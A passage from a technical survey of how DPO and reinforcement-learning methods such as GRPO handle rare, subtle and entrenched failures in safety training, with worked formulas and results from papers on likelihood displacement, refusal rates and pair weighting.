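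Their experiments suggest that squeezing also occurs in language models. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with DPO on 5,000 general preference pairs written by people or other models. Preferred responses, rejected responses and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The other responses lost probability faster when a longer SFT stage, which makes the distribution more peaked, preceded DPO.

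In safety training, the effect of squeezing depends on what the policy does most often. If the policy nearly always refuses, squeezing should mainly make its most common refusal more likely. If it nearly always complies, training against an unusual harmful answer may make the usual harmful answer more likely, unless the preferred refusal gains enough probability to offset this.

### When the rejected response gains probability

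Displacement can also work the other way, so that both responses become more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace both outcomes to what they call gradient entanglement. Let u be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and v the gradient of the rejected one's. After a small DPO step, the changes are approximately

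preferred: C(‖u‖² − u · v)

rejected: C(u · v − ‖v‖²)

where C is the learning rate times the pair's weight. The product u · v appears in both lines, so neither response moves independently of the other. The change in the margin is C‖u − v‖², which is never negative, whatever happens to the two responses separately. In the following examples, u · v is always 2.

| ‖u‖² | ‖v‖² | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
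| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9 | +7C | −7C |
| 1 | 9 | −1C | −7C |
| 9 | 1 | +7C | +1C |

In the last row, the rejected response gains probability because its own gradient is small and the update that strongly raises a similar preferred response raises it too. If the rejected response is unsafe, the model becomes more likely to give it even as the DPO loss improves. A large difference in length between the two responses can make one gradient much larger than the other, so a brief harmful answer may be especially likely to gain probability when it is paired with a long refusal in similar language.

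When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, the preferred and rejected summaries both became more likely in Mistral 7B and both became less likely in Llama-3 8B. They found that the gradient for the rejected response is usually larger than the gradient for the preferred one, which makes it more common for both to become less likely. These results don't show how often safety training makes an unsafe answer more likely.

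Shared wording increases u · v. In one test, GPT-2 small had to label the sentiment of a statement. The preferred response gained probability when the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It lost probability when both continued with the same words, and it lost more when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the two contrasting words pointed in partly opposite directions, while those for identical words were often nearly the same. The two pyramid-scheme refusals have this structure because they end with identical offers.

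The formulas didn't fully explain even this small test. Based on the measured gradients, the preferred response should still have gained probability in the cases with shared endings, but it didn't. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their approximation, which assumes very small steps, may be too loose.

### Repairs tested on refusals

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to stop their models from refusing less often after training. The first kept only the 5% of preference pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The second added an SFT term for the preferred response to the DPO loss. The third replaced the sampled pairs with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each with a refusal and a non-refusal that other models had written and people had labelled.

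| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% with lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose by more than with the SFT term |

The filter worked even though it left only about 18 pairs, but some of the protection may have come from training less. At 32 pairs per update, one pass through 18 pairs is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full data. A run on 18 random pairs would help to settle whether this mattered. Shorter training can't easily explain why refusals increased, though, and in most of the kept pairs the two responses did differ in whether they refused. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and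 keeping more made the refusal rate fall again.

The SFT term works because it pushes the probability of the preferred refusal up more strongly if DPO starts to lower it. Razin and colleagues tried three strengths of the term and reported the one that produced the most refusals on the training set, so the filter outperformed a reasonably tuned SFT term. The term also rewards one exact wording, while the filter leaves the model free to refuse in other words.

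The results for the gold pairs seem to contradict a common recommendation. Ren and Sutherland argue that developers should sample responses from the current policy, because the policy finds these more likely than other text and so they cause less squeezing. They did not measure this benefit directly. On SORRY-Bench, training on pairs sampled from the policy made the model less safe, while training on the gold pairs, which came from other models, did not. The gold pairs were used with a learning rate only a fifth as high, which may explain part of the difference. Another plausible explanation is that sampling twice from a model that usually refuses tends to produce two similar refusals, whereas the gold pairs always contrasted a refusal with an answer. Sampling from the policy may still be a good idea if developers discard the pairs in which both responses refuse.

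### When displacement is harmless

The filtered runs also show that displacement isn't always a problem. In Gemma, the preferred refusals lost nearly as much log-probability as in the failed run, yet the model refused more often. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the one that loses it, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

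In an extreme but benign case from the single-token experiments, Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Nearly all of the lost probability went to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Displacement is probably often benign in general instruction training too, where a request may have many good answers and DPO has a good record. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement usually makes models unsafe.

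A rise or fall in log-probability is therefore an unreliable sign of whether safety training is working. Developers need to sample responses during training and count the refusals.

### Repairs that change the training method

Most other repairs aim to protect the preferred response's log-probability, and researchers have tested them mainly on general preference data. Ren and Sutherland add the rejected responses to the SFT data before DPO begins, so that DPO doesn't have to push down text that is already very unlikely. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, the resulting model did slightly worse than an ordinary one after SFT, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Applying this method to safety data would mean first training the model to give the harmful answers.

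Yuan and colleagues propose scaling u and v to the same length before each step. To a first approximation, the step then can't lower the probability of the preferred response or raise that of the rejected one. They also propose applying the loss only to the tokens that distinguish the two responses, which would leave out shared text such as a closing offer of help.

A more recent method puts a gate on the rejected response. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) multiply the rejected response's term in the DPO margin by

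g = σ(50(s − 0.1))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. When s is 0.2, g is 0.99 and training is almost unchanged. At 0.1 the gate halves the push on the rejected response, and at 0.02 it removes about 98% of it. The gate also delays saturation. The loss no longer counts most of the rejected response's decline towards the margin, so the pair keeps more of its weight and continues to push the preferred response up.

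Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M with a general preference data set. The changes below are in log-probability, and "unrelated" refers to other responses they tracked.

| Method | Increase in margin | Change in preferred | Change in unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
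| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO, which adds a term that holds the implied rewards near fixed targets, does almost as well as the gate on the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland's remedy didn't prevent displacement here. IPO did better, presumably because its target is finite, but it doesn't reliably prevent displacement. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, it displaced the preferred refusals even more than DPO did.

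The size of the drop also varied widely between models. On the same data, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. With the gate, this log-probability rose in all eight combinations of four models and two data sets. It is less certain that the gate improves the responses themselves. Models with the gate won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons with their counterparts without it, but the test used only 30 prompts.

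*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead. It attributes squeezing to downward pushes that grow rapidly in directions where the loss curves sharply. Its method, logits-SAM, slightly perturbs the output layer when computing each update, which discourages movement in those directions. The paper reports consistent gains over ordinary DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

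A gate based on low probability may do little to prevent the failure on SORRY-Bench. The policy generated both refusals in a typical pair, so their tokens were likely at the start of training and the gate would have been open. It would have started to close only after training had made the rejected refusal very unlikely, and by then the model might already have been complying more often.

The gate could also weaken DPO's advantage on rare failures. If a harmful answer contains mostly improbable tokens, perhaps because another model wrote it, the gate will remove most of the push against it from the first step. The risk is smaller if the answer is rare only because the policy seldom begins it, since each token after the opening may be quite likely, which keeps s high and the gate open.

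## Egregious, subtle and entrenched failures in preference pairs

DPO initially gives the same weight to a pair whose rejected response is a bomb recipe and a pair whose rejected response is slightly curt. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) trace this to the loss's underlying Bradley–Terry model, which describes how likely raters are to prefer one response to another but has no term for how much worse the rejected response is.

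Agreement between raters could supply some of this information, because DPO pushes similar pairs further when their labels agree more consistently. But *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out that most data sets use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice. Even a full count of votes would measure how clear the difference is, not how much it matters, since every rater may agree about something as minor as a spelling mistake.

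Meta collected more detailed labels for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators chose the better of two responses and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. They also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. Meta used these pairs to train reward models. If it had used plain DPO instead, which weights all pairs equally at the start of training, 82% of that initial weight would have gone to pairs whose two responses had the same safety label. These pairs are much like the pairs of near-identical refusals that made Llama-3 refuse less.

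### When the reference model favours the bad response

DPO measures progress from the reference model, so its loss on a pair can be small while the policy still prefers the bad response. Let c be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the bad response exceeds that for the good one. The policy ranks the two correctly once the margin, meaning its shift towards the good response relative to the reference model, exceeds c. At a margin of c, the gradient weight is βσ(−βc) and the loss is −log σ(βc).

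The table applies these formulas to three entrenched failures. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5β and a loss of 0.69. The last column uses the earlier two-response toy model with a learning rate of 1.

| Gap c in favour of the bad response | β | Weight when the ranking flips | Loss when the ranking flips | Steps needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.9 (odds of 999 to 1) | 0.1 | 0.33β | 0.41 | 84 |
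| 6.9 (odds of 999 to 1) | 1 | 0.001β | 0.001 | 500 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.007β | 0.007 | 7,600 |

With β = 0.1, the 999-to-1 failure still has two thirds of its starting weight when the ranking flips, so saturation hardly slows its correction. With β = 1, its weight is almost zero by then, although the policy still gives the bad response half the time. Under SFT, the weight at that point would still be 0.5.

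The third failure saturates even at β = 0.1. Replacing the reference model during training would help, as it did for Xu and colleagues, who replaced theirs every 200 steps. If a developer divides the gap of 50 into five stages of 10 and updates the reference model after each, the weight never falls below 0.27β. The toy model then takes about 680 steps instead of 7,600.

### How often trained models rank pairs correctly

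*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the chat models tested scored below 60% on common preference data sets. On AlpacaFarm, one of these sets, four 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO or RLHF scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% with probabilities normalised for length. A model that perfectly optimised its training objective would typically have scored 93% to 99% without normalisation and 73% to 98% with it.

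To see how the rankings changed during training, researchers used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. In the Pythia model, the loss fell steadily and the margins grew, mostly on pairs that the reference model had already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs had flipped. Many more flipped only after the model had begun to overfit.

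Training for longer is therefore an unattractive remedy. The researchers also measured how often a judge preferred the Pythia model's answers. This win rate rose with ranking accuracy early in training, but later fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

The paper argues that the DPO loss causes the failure to flip rankings, and that even mild errors in the reference model can make correction virtually impossible. This seems too strong for small gaps. The 999-to-1 pair is a serious error, yet with β = 0.1 its weight stays high until the ranking flips. Saturation better explains the failure on pairs with gaps of tens of log units, which often involve long responses. The paper did find that the pairs hardest to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones.

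Ranking accuracy is also a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time. The preferred refusal in the data has 200 tokens and the harmful answer has 20. If every token after the first has probability 0.9 in both responses, the harmful answer is about 170,000 times as likely as that exact refusal. The pair counts as wrongly ranked, although the model almost always refuses. The low scores show that preference training leaves many rankings unchanged, but not that the corresponding failures are still common.

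### Easily distinguished behaviours come first

Subtle failures start with the same weight as egregious ones, but a model may still learn to avoid them more slowly. Im and Li (2024) studied this in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, using statements that express a personality trait, belief or goal. For each trait, belief or goal, they used 500 statements that fitted it and 500 that didn't. They asked Llama-2-7B whether it would say each statement, and used DPO to train it to prefer "Yes" for the statements that fitted and "No" for those that didn't.

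Im and Li call a behaviour distinguishable if the model's hidden embeddings for the two groups are far apart on average. Among the five behaviours they compared, the loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable, "subscribes to Buddhism", and slowest for the least, "subscribes to average utilitarianism". The second least distinguishable was willingness to build an AI with different goals in order to accomplish a task, which matters more for safety than either of those. The pattern was similar whether they trained only the output layer or the whole model, and when they used Mistral-7B.

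Their theory explains the order for the output layer. For behaviour i, let bᵢ be the average embedding of the statements that fit the behaviour minus the average embedding of those that don't. DPO's first update on a mixture of behaviours is proportional to the mean of all the bᵢ, and the update's benefit to behaviour i is proportional to the dot product of that mean with bᵢ.

Take an obvious behaviour whose b has length 4 and a subtle one whose b has length 1. The benefits of the first update then depend on the angle between them:

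| Angle between the two differences | Benefit to the obvious behaviour | Benefit to the subtle behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 9 | 1.5 |
| 90° | 8 | 0.5 |
| 120° | 7 | −0.5 |

At 90°, the obvious behaviour improves 16 times as much as the subtle one, although every example has the same weight. At 120°, training on both at once makes the subtle one worse. When Im and Li trained pairs of behaviours together, the loss fell faster on the more distinguishable one, as predicted, and the difference was larger when the theory predicted a larger gap.

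After DPO, the two groups of statements were further apart in the model's embeddings. This separation made the training easier to reverse. When Im and Li flipped the labels, models already trained with DPO learned the opposite preferences faster than the original model.

In the experiment, the model classified ready-made statements with one-word answers. A model that has learned to say "No" to a statement about deceiving users may still deceive them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the order in which DPO learns distinctions, but weaker evidence about the order in which misbehaviour disappears.

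### What happens to small-gap pairs

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) defined the difficulty of a pair of full responses by the gap between the quality ratings that language models had given them. In both data sets they examined, about half the pairs had a gap below 1. They then ran DPO on three groups of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one each with large, medium and small gaps. With smaller gaps, the training loss fell more slowly, the margins grew less and the finished Llama-3-8B model won fewer comparisons.

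MixDPO runs DPO on the pairs in order from large gaps to small, but switches to SFT on the preferred response for the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. The table compares it with standard DPO on Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | DPO | MixDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 9.37% | 14.42% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, unadjusted | 16.77% | 36.65% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 20.4% | 16.6% |
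| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 5.94 | 6.17 |

The result is mixed because performance dropped on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Part of the gain also came from sorting the pairs. In a comparison that kept the sorting fixed, SFT on the hard pairs still gave a higher length-adjusted win rate than leaving them out. But the method was sensitive to the cut-off. When about half of all pairs went to SFT, the adjusted win rate fell to 3.80%, well below DPO's.

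SFT avoids likelihood displacement because it doesn't train on the rejected response. If that response contains a subtle falsehood, SFT makes the honest answer more likely without specifically penalizing the falsehood.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the difficulty of 300 held-out pairs by the training step after which each pair's βm stayed above 0.4. The pairs crossed this threshold in much the same order across 10 runs with different training data for each of four models. Because this measure takes a lot of compute, the researchers replaced it with each pair's DPO loss under models trained on other pairs, which had a correlation of about 0.93 with the original measure.

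Removing the harder 40% or 50% of pairs improved all four models tested on both data sets. The resulting method, Selective DPO, raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9% to 16% over DPO. In Pang and colleagues' comparison, however, it scored slightly below DPO on the length-adjusted measure for Llama-3-8B and far below it for the instruction-tuned version (3.25% against 19.53%). The benefit of discarding hard pairs may therefore depend heavily on the set-up.

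Gao and colleagues' measure poses a particular problem for safety data. A pair gets a high loss if training on other pairs doesn't teach the model to rank it correctly. Such a pair may be confusing or mislabelled, but it may also be the only example of an unusual failure. A developer who discards the half of a data set with the highest losses could discard that example.

### Too little gradient or too much noise

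The two main explanations for why DPO does badly on subtle failures are that the pairs produce too little gradient and that too many of their labels are wrong.

The gradient explanation depends on the difference between the two responses' gradients, which nearly cancel when the responses are almost the same. It can't rely on saturation, because a pair's weight stays close to β/2 when its margin grows slowly. Im and Li's results support this explanation, since their labels were based on the trait each statement had been written to express and were presumably mostly correct.

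Preference labels appear to be noisier when the two responses are similar. Meta's safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of held-out safety pairs in which one response was significantly better, but on far fewer of the closer pairs. Annotators also agreed with each other less often on similar responses.

The third column below shows what these figures would imply for DPO at β = 0.1 if every disagreement were a wrong label. That assumption overstates the noise, because the reward model also makes mistakes.

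| Annotator's rating | Reward model's agreement | Reduction in the odds of the bad response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 1.5 trillion times |
| Better | 76.3% | 120,000 times |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 660 times |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 8 times |

Gao and colleagues tested the noise explanation by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they conclude that wrong labels aren't the main cause. The test rules out that most of these labels were wrong, but not that they were close to random. If 45% of them were wrong, flipping them all would make 55% wrong, so it wouldn't improve the labels.

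They also found that changing the learning rate neither prevented nor delayed the drop, so a shortage of gradient is unlikely to be the whole cause. The drop was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on a smaller, cleaner data set, which is consistent with the noise explanation. But larger models benefited from harder pairs. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Using a larger model doesn't correct wrong labels, so some of the hard pairs must have contained a real distinction that the smaller model couldn't learn.

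Both explanations are probably partly right. Similar gradients explain why models learn subtle distinctions slowly even from clean labels, and label noise explains why more training on ordinary preference data may not help. Giving subtle pairs more weight would address the slow learning but make the effect of label noise worse.

### Adding severity to the loss

Meta used its four-point ratings when training the reward models. The standard loss for a pair is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Meta changed it to

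−log σ(d − k)

where k is larger for pairs with a stronger preference. The weight becomes σ(k − d). When the reward model already scores a refusal 3 points above a bomb recipe, the standard loss has a weight of only 0.05. With k = 3 the weight is 0.5, so training continues to widen the gap. Meta found that this improved the accuracy of its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. The wider gap matters later, because RLHF uses the scores as rewards.

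DPO with an offset, or ODPO, makes the same change to DPO. Its loss is

−log σ(βm − Δ), with Δ = α log g

where g is the difference between the two responses' quality scores and α sets the strength of the offset. With α = 1, which Amini and colleagues used in most experiments, the starting weight works out as βg/(1 + g). A pair with a gap of 1 gets the usual 0.5β. A gap of 6, the largest possible on a seven-point scale, gives 0.86β, and a gap of 0.05 gives 0.05β.

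When the labels are noisy enough to give DPO a finite final margin, ODPO's offset also adds Δ/β to that margin. At β = 0.1, a gap of 6 reduces the final odds of the bad response by a further factor of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. With the offset, the severity of a failure affects both how soon DPO corrects it and how thoroughly.

Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on toxic language with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They sampled two continuations of each prompt and scored them with a toxicity classifier. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO. An extra 1,000 pairs seem unlikely to make so much difference, so some of the contrast may be due to chance.

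If the scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, the difference g between them was never above 1, so the offset was never positive and no pair started training with more weight than under DPO. ODPO would then have worked by reducing the weight of pairs with small differences, leaving severe pairs with a larger share of the gradient.

The results on summaries were less clear. Amini and colleagues used human ratings to set the offset and compared ODPO with DPO on 100 prompts at five sampling temperatures. ODPO won between 48% and 62% of the comparisons. It may be most useful where severity varies widely and data are scarce, as is often the case in safety training. But it needs a score that reflects severity, and a toxicity classifier will give a low score to dangerous instructions written in polite language.

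### Changing the weight of misranked pairs

Other methods adjust a pair's weight according to how the model currently handles it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reduce the weight of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Let q = σ(βm), which is the probability that DPO's implicit reward model assigns to the correct preference. FocalPO replaces the DPO loss, −log q, with −q^γ log q. Differentiating gives the weight

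βq^γ(1 − q)(1 + γ log q)

Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.05. They also tried the reverse, a loss of −(1 − q) log q, which favours misranked pairs.

| βm | DPO | FocalPO | Reverse version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 1.00β | 0.30β | 1.00β |
| −5 | 0.99β | 0.58β | 1.02β |
| −2 | 0.88β | 0.71β | 1.00β |
| 0 | 0.50β | 0.47β | 0.42β |
| 2 | 0.12β | 0.12β | 0.03β |

FocalPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B. The reverse version did worse than DPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that training should focus on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

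FocalPO still gives a moderately misranked pair more weight than a correctly ranked one, and differs from DPO mainly on badly misranked pairs. The reverse version of FocalPO hardly increases the weight of misranked pairs, because DPO already gives them close to the maximum. It mainly cuts the weight of correctly ranked pairs, by about three quarters at βm = 2. It may have done badly because these pairs saturated too early.

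Liu and colleagues cite DPO's rarely flipping the reference model's wrong rankings as their motivation for FocalPO, but FocalPO also doesn't address this problem. It treats a pair as misranked if its margin is negative, meaning that training has moved the pair in the wrong direction. Every margin is zero at the start, so a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by 999 to 1 starts with the same weight as any other. Like KTO, FocalPO reduces the weight of pairs that training has made worse.

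Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They score each pair by its squared gradient divided by the local curvature of the loss. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is (1 − q)²/(q(1 − q)) = (1 − q)/q, which is 0.01 at q = 0.99, 1 at q = 0.5 and 99 at q = 0.01. Their method trains only on the highest-scoring pairs, so it favours pairs that the model confidently ranks wrongly.

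On mathematics problems, this method beat training on all 4,134 pairs with Qwen models of several sizes. The scores also had to be updated during training, because a list of hard pairs drawn up beforehand would soon have been out of date. The correlation between the rankings of the pairs at steps 50 and 250 was below 0.5.

### Giving more weight to the worst group

A developer can also adjust weights for whole groups of pairs, such as different kinds of dangerous request. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of that name.) Each group has a weight a, and a pair's total weight is proportional to

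(a/n) βσ(−βm)

where n is the number of pairs in the group. Dividing by n stops large groups from dominating. After each example, the algorithm multiplies the group's weight by an exponential function of the loss and rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose two groups of equal size start with equal weights, and each example multiplies its group's weight by exp(0.1 × loss). If the average loss is 0.6 in one group and 0.1 in the other, the first has 92% of the total weight after 50 examples from each. The extra weight on the higher-loss group could counteract the tendency to learn obvious behaviours first.

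Ramesh and colleagues tested a version based on IPO with Gemma-2B and survey answers from five countries. Compared with ordinary IPO, this version lowered the loss and raised accuracy for the worst-performing country. The algorithm gave more weight to the two countries on which the model did worst before preference training. The researchers acknowledge that concentrating on the worst group can reduce average performance, and that the method offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

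Loss is an imperfect guide to which failures remain. The 999-to-1 failure has a loss of only 0.41 when the model still gives the bad response half the time, so a group of such failures could lose weight too soon. Conversely, if 45% of a group's labels are wrong, its average loss can't fall below about 0.69, which is where DPO starts. The algorithm would keep adding weight to that group even though the model had nothing more to learn from it.

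### Should hard pairs count for more?

These methods give conflicting advice, partly because they define hard pairs differently.

| Work | What makes a pair hard | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Models trained on other pairs give it a high loss | Remove it |
| Pang and colleagues | The ratings are close | Use SFT instead |
| Amini and colleagues | The scores are close | Reduce its weight |
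| Liu and colleagues | Its margin is negative | Reduce its weight |
| Wu and colleagues | Its margin is negative | Train on it first |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Its group has a high loss | Increase its weight |

The findings of Liu's and Wu's groups directly conflict, and the quality of the labels may explain why. Wu and colleagues used correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, so when the model confidently disagreed with a label, the model was usually wrong. Liu and colleagues used general preferences labelled by GPT-4 or a reward model, so the label could easily be wrong instead.

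Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe such a mistake, in which a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model's own implicit rewards favoured the right one by 5.5. A rule that selects pairs with the largest shortfall would add these figures and give the pair a very high priority of 11.7. Huang and colleagues instead subtract the size of the language model's preference from the size of the reward gap, whichever response the language model prefers. The pair then scores 0.7, below the data set's average of about 1.3. When they selected the top 10% of pairs with each rule, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often for the pairs selected by subtraction.

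The second rule could also exclude the most important safety pairs. If an earlier stage of training has taught a model to favour a seriously harmful response, a correct label will conflict with the model's preference just as strongly as the wrong label did in that example, and developers can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone. Meta's figures suggest that labels are most reliable when one response is significantly better, so developers have good reason to keep conflicting pairs that involve egregious failures and check them by hand. For subtle failures, they would need better labels before giving the pairs more weight.

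## Rare, entrenched and egregious failures under reinforcement learning

DPO can correct a failure that the policy rarely produces if the data contain a pair that shows it. Reinforcement learning learns only from differences in reward between responses that the policy samples. In the two-response model, a failure of probability p and reward gap R therefore has a weight of p(1 − p)R, which is tiny if the failure is very rare (p near 0) or very entrenched (p near 1). *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for any number of responses.

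### Prompts on which the rewards hardly vary

Let V be the expected reward on one prompt and S the standard deviation of the rewards that the policy's responses earn on it. The theorem puts a ceiling on the size of V's gradient:

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγ · S^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the response in tokens and γ measures how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. The formula does not include the average reward, so if all the responses to a prompt are equally terrible, the gradient is as close to zero as if they were all equally good.

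With a reward gap of 1 and a failure rate of 0.1%, S is about 0.03 and S^(2/3) is 0.1. The exact weight in the two-response model is 0.001, so the ceiling is loose. Adam can't correct for such differences between prompts in the same batch.

The experiments trained GPT-2 and T5-base, two small pretrained models, on the seven text-generation tasks in the GRUE benchmark. Three tasks contained many prompts whose rewards were low and hardly varied between samples. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the model had to answer questions about a passage but often continued the text instead, so nearly every sample earned the same low reward. Reinforcement learning changed the average reward on such prompts much less than on others. The correlation between the initial spread of a prompt's rewards and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under SFT.

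Poor exploration could also explain this, since a policy that never samples a good answer can't learn that the answer is good. Razin and colleagues therefore built classification tasks small enough that they could compute the exact expected gradient over all labels. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a single correct one. When the correct label was not one of these, SFT learned it quickly, but reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even though every update took the correct label into account. For a simplified linear model, they prove that training time grows at least in proportion to 1/S² under reinforcement learning but only in proportion to log(1/S) under SFT.

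A short SFT stage before reinforcement learning solved most of the problem. On NarrativeQA, the average training reward was 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 with SFT first. Higher learning rates, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output all did worse than the default settings. An SFT stage with only 40% of the usual steps on 1% of the prompts still led to 96% of the final reward achieved with a full SFT stage. SFT apparently only has to make good answers common enough for the policy to sample them. However, the models were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

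Developers can correct an entrenched failure, such as always complying with a certain kind of dangerous request, by teaching the policy a few refusals with SFT and then training it with reinforcement learning. This doesn't work for rare failures, because SFT on refusals makes the failure rarer and the rewards even more alike.

### One failure in a thousand, sixteen samples at a time

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

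Suppose a policy fails on a prompt once in 1,000 samples, and GRPO draws groups of 16 with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for a failure. Only about 1.6% of groups (1 − 0.999¹⁶) contain a failure, and the other 98.4% give no signal about it. When a group contains one failure, its mean reward is 15/16 and its standard deviation is √15/16, so the failure gets an advantage of −√15, or about −3.9, and each of the 15 safe responses gets about +0.26. The correction is strong, but it occurs only about once in 63 groups.

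*ExTra* (2026) proves that when the rewards in a group are identical, only the KL penalty, if developers use one, still affects the update. So if safety training has already made the failure rarer than in the reference model, the penalty will slightly raise its probability in most groups.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update from a group of G responses when rewards are 0 or 1. If k responses fail, the update is the average gradient of the safe responses minus that of the failures, with the difference multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This factor is largest, at 0.5, when half the responses fail, and is about half that, 0.24, when one in 16 fails.

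The next table shows this factor averaged over groups of 16, including those without a failure. The last column omits the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does.

| Failure rate | Groups with both outcomes | Average weight, GRPO | Average weight without the division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.0039 | 0.0009 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.037 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.26 | 0.084 |
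| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The division roughly doubles the weight of a common failure and quadruples that of a rare one, which shifts some training towards rare failures. But a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time still gets less than a hundredth of the weight of one that occurs 50% of the time. In the limit of very large groups, GRPO's weight would be √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.03 at a failure rate of 0.1%. Getting within 5% of that limit takes about 2,500 samples per prompt by Bay and Yearick's formula, which they warn underestimates the number needed at rates this extreme.

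They also estimated how common identical rewards are in ordinary training, from Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each of 215,608 mathematics problems. Rewards would be identical within 44% of groups of 8 and 17% of groups of 64. Safety training may well have a larger share of such groups, since a chat model that has been through SFT already refuses most plainly dangerous requests.

### Policies that almost never behave well

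The table also applies in reverse, to rare refusals. If a policy refuses a dangerous request only once in 1,000 samples, 98.4% of its groups of 16 contain only harmful answers. GRPO makes no update from these groups, just as it makes none from a group of 16 refusals. In the rare group with one refusal, that refusal gets an advantage of +3.9.

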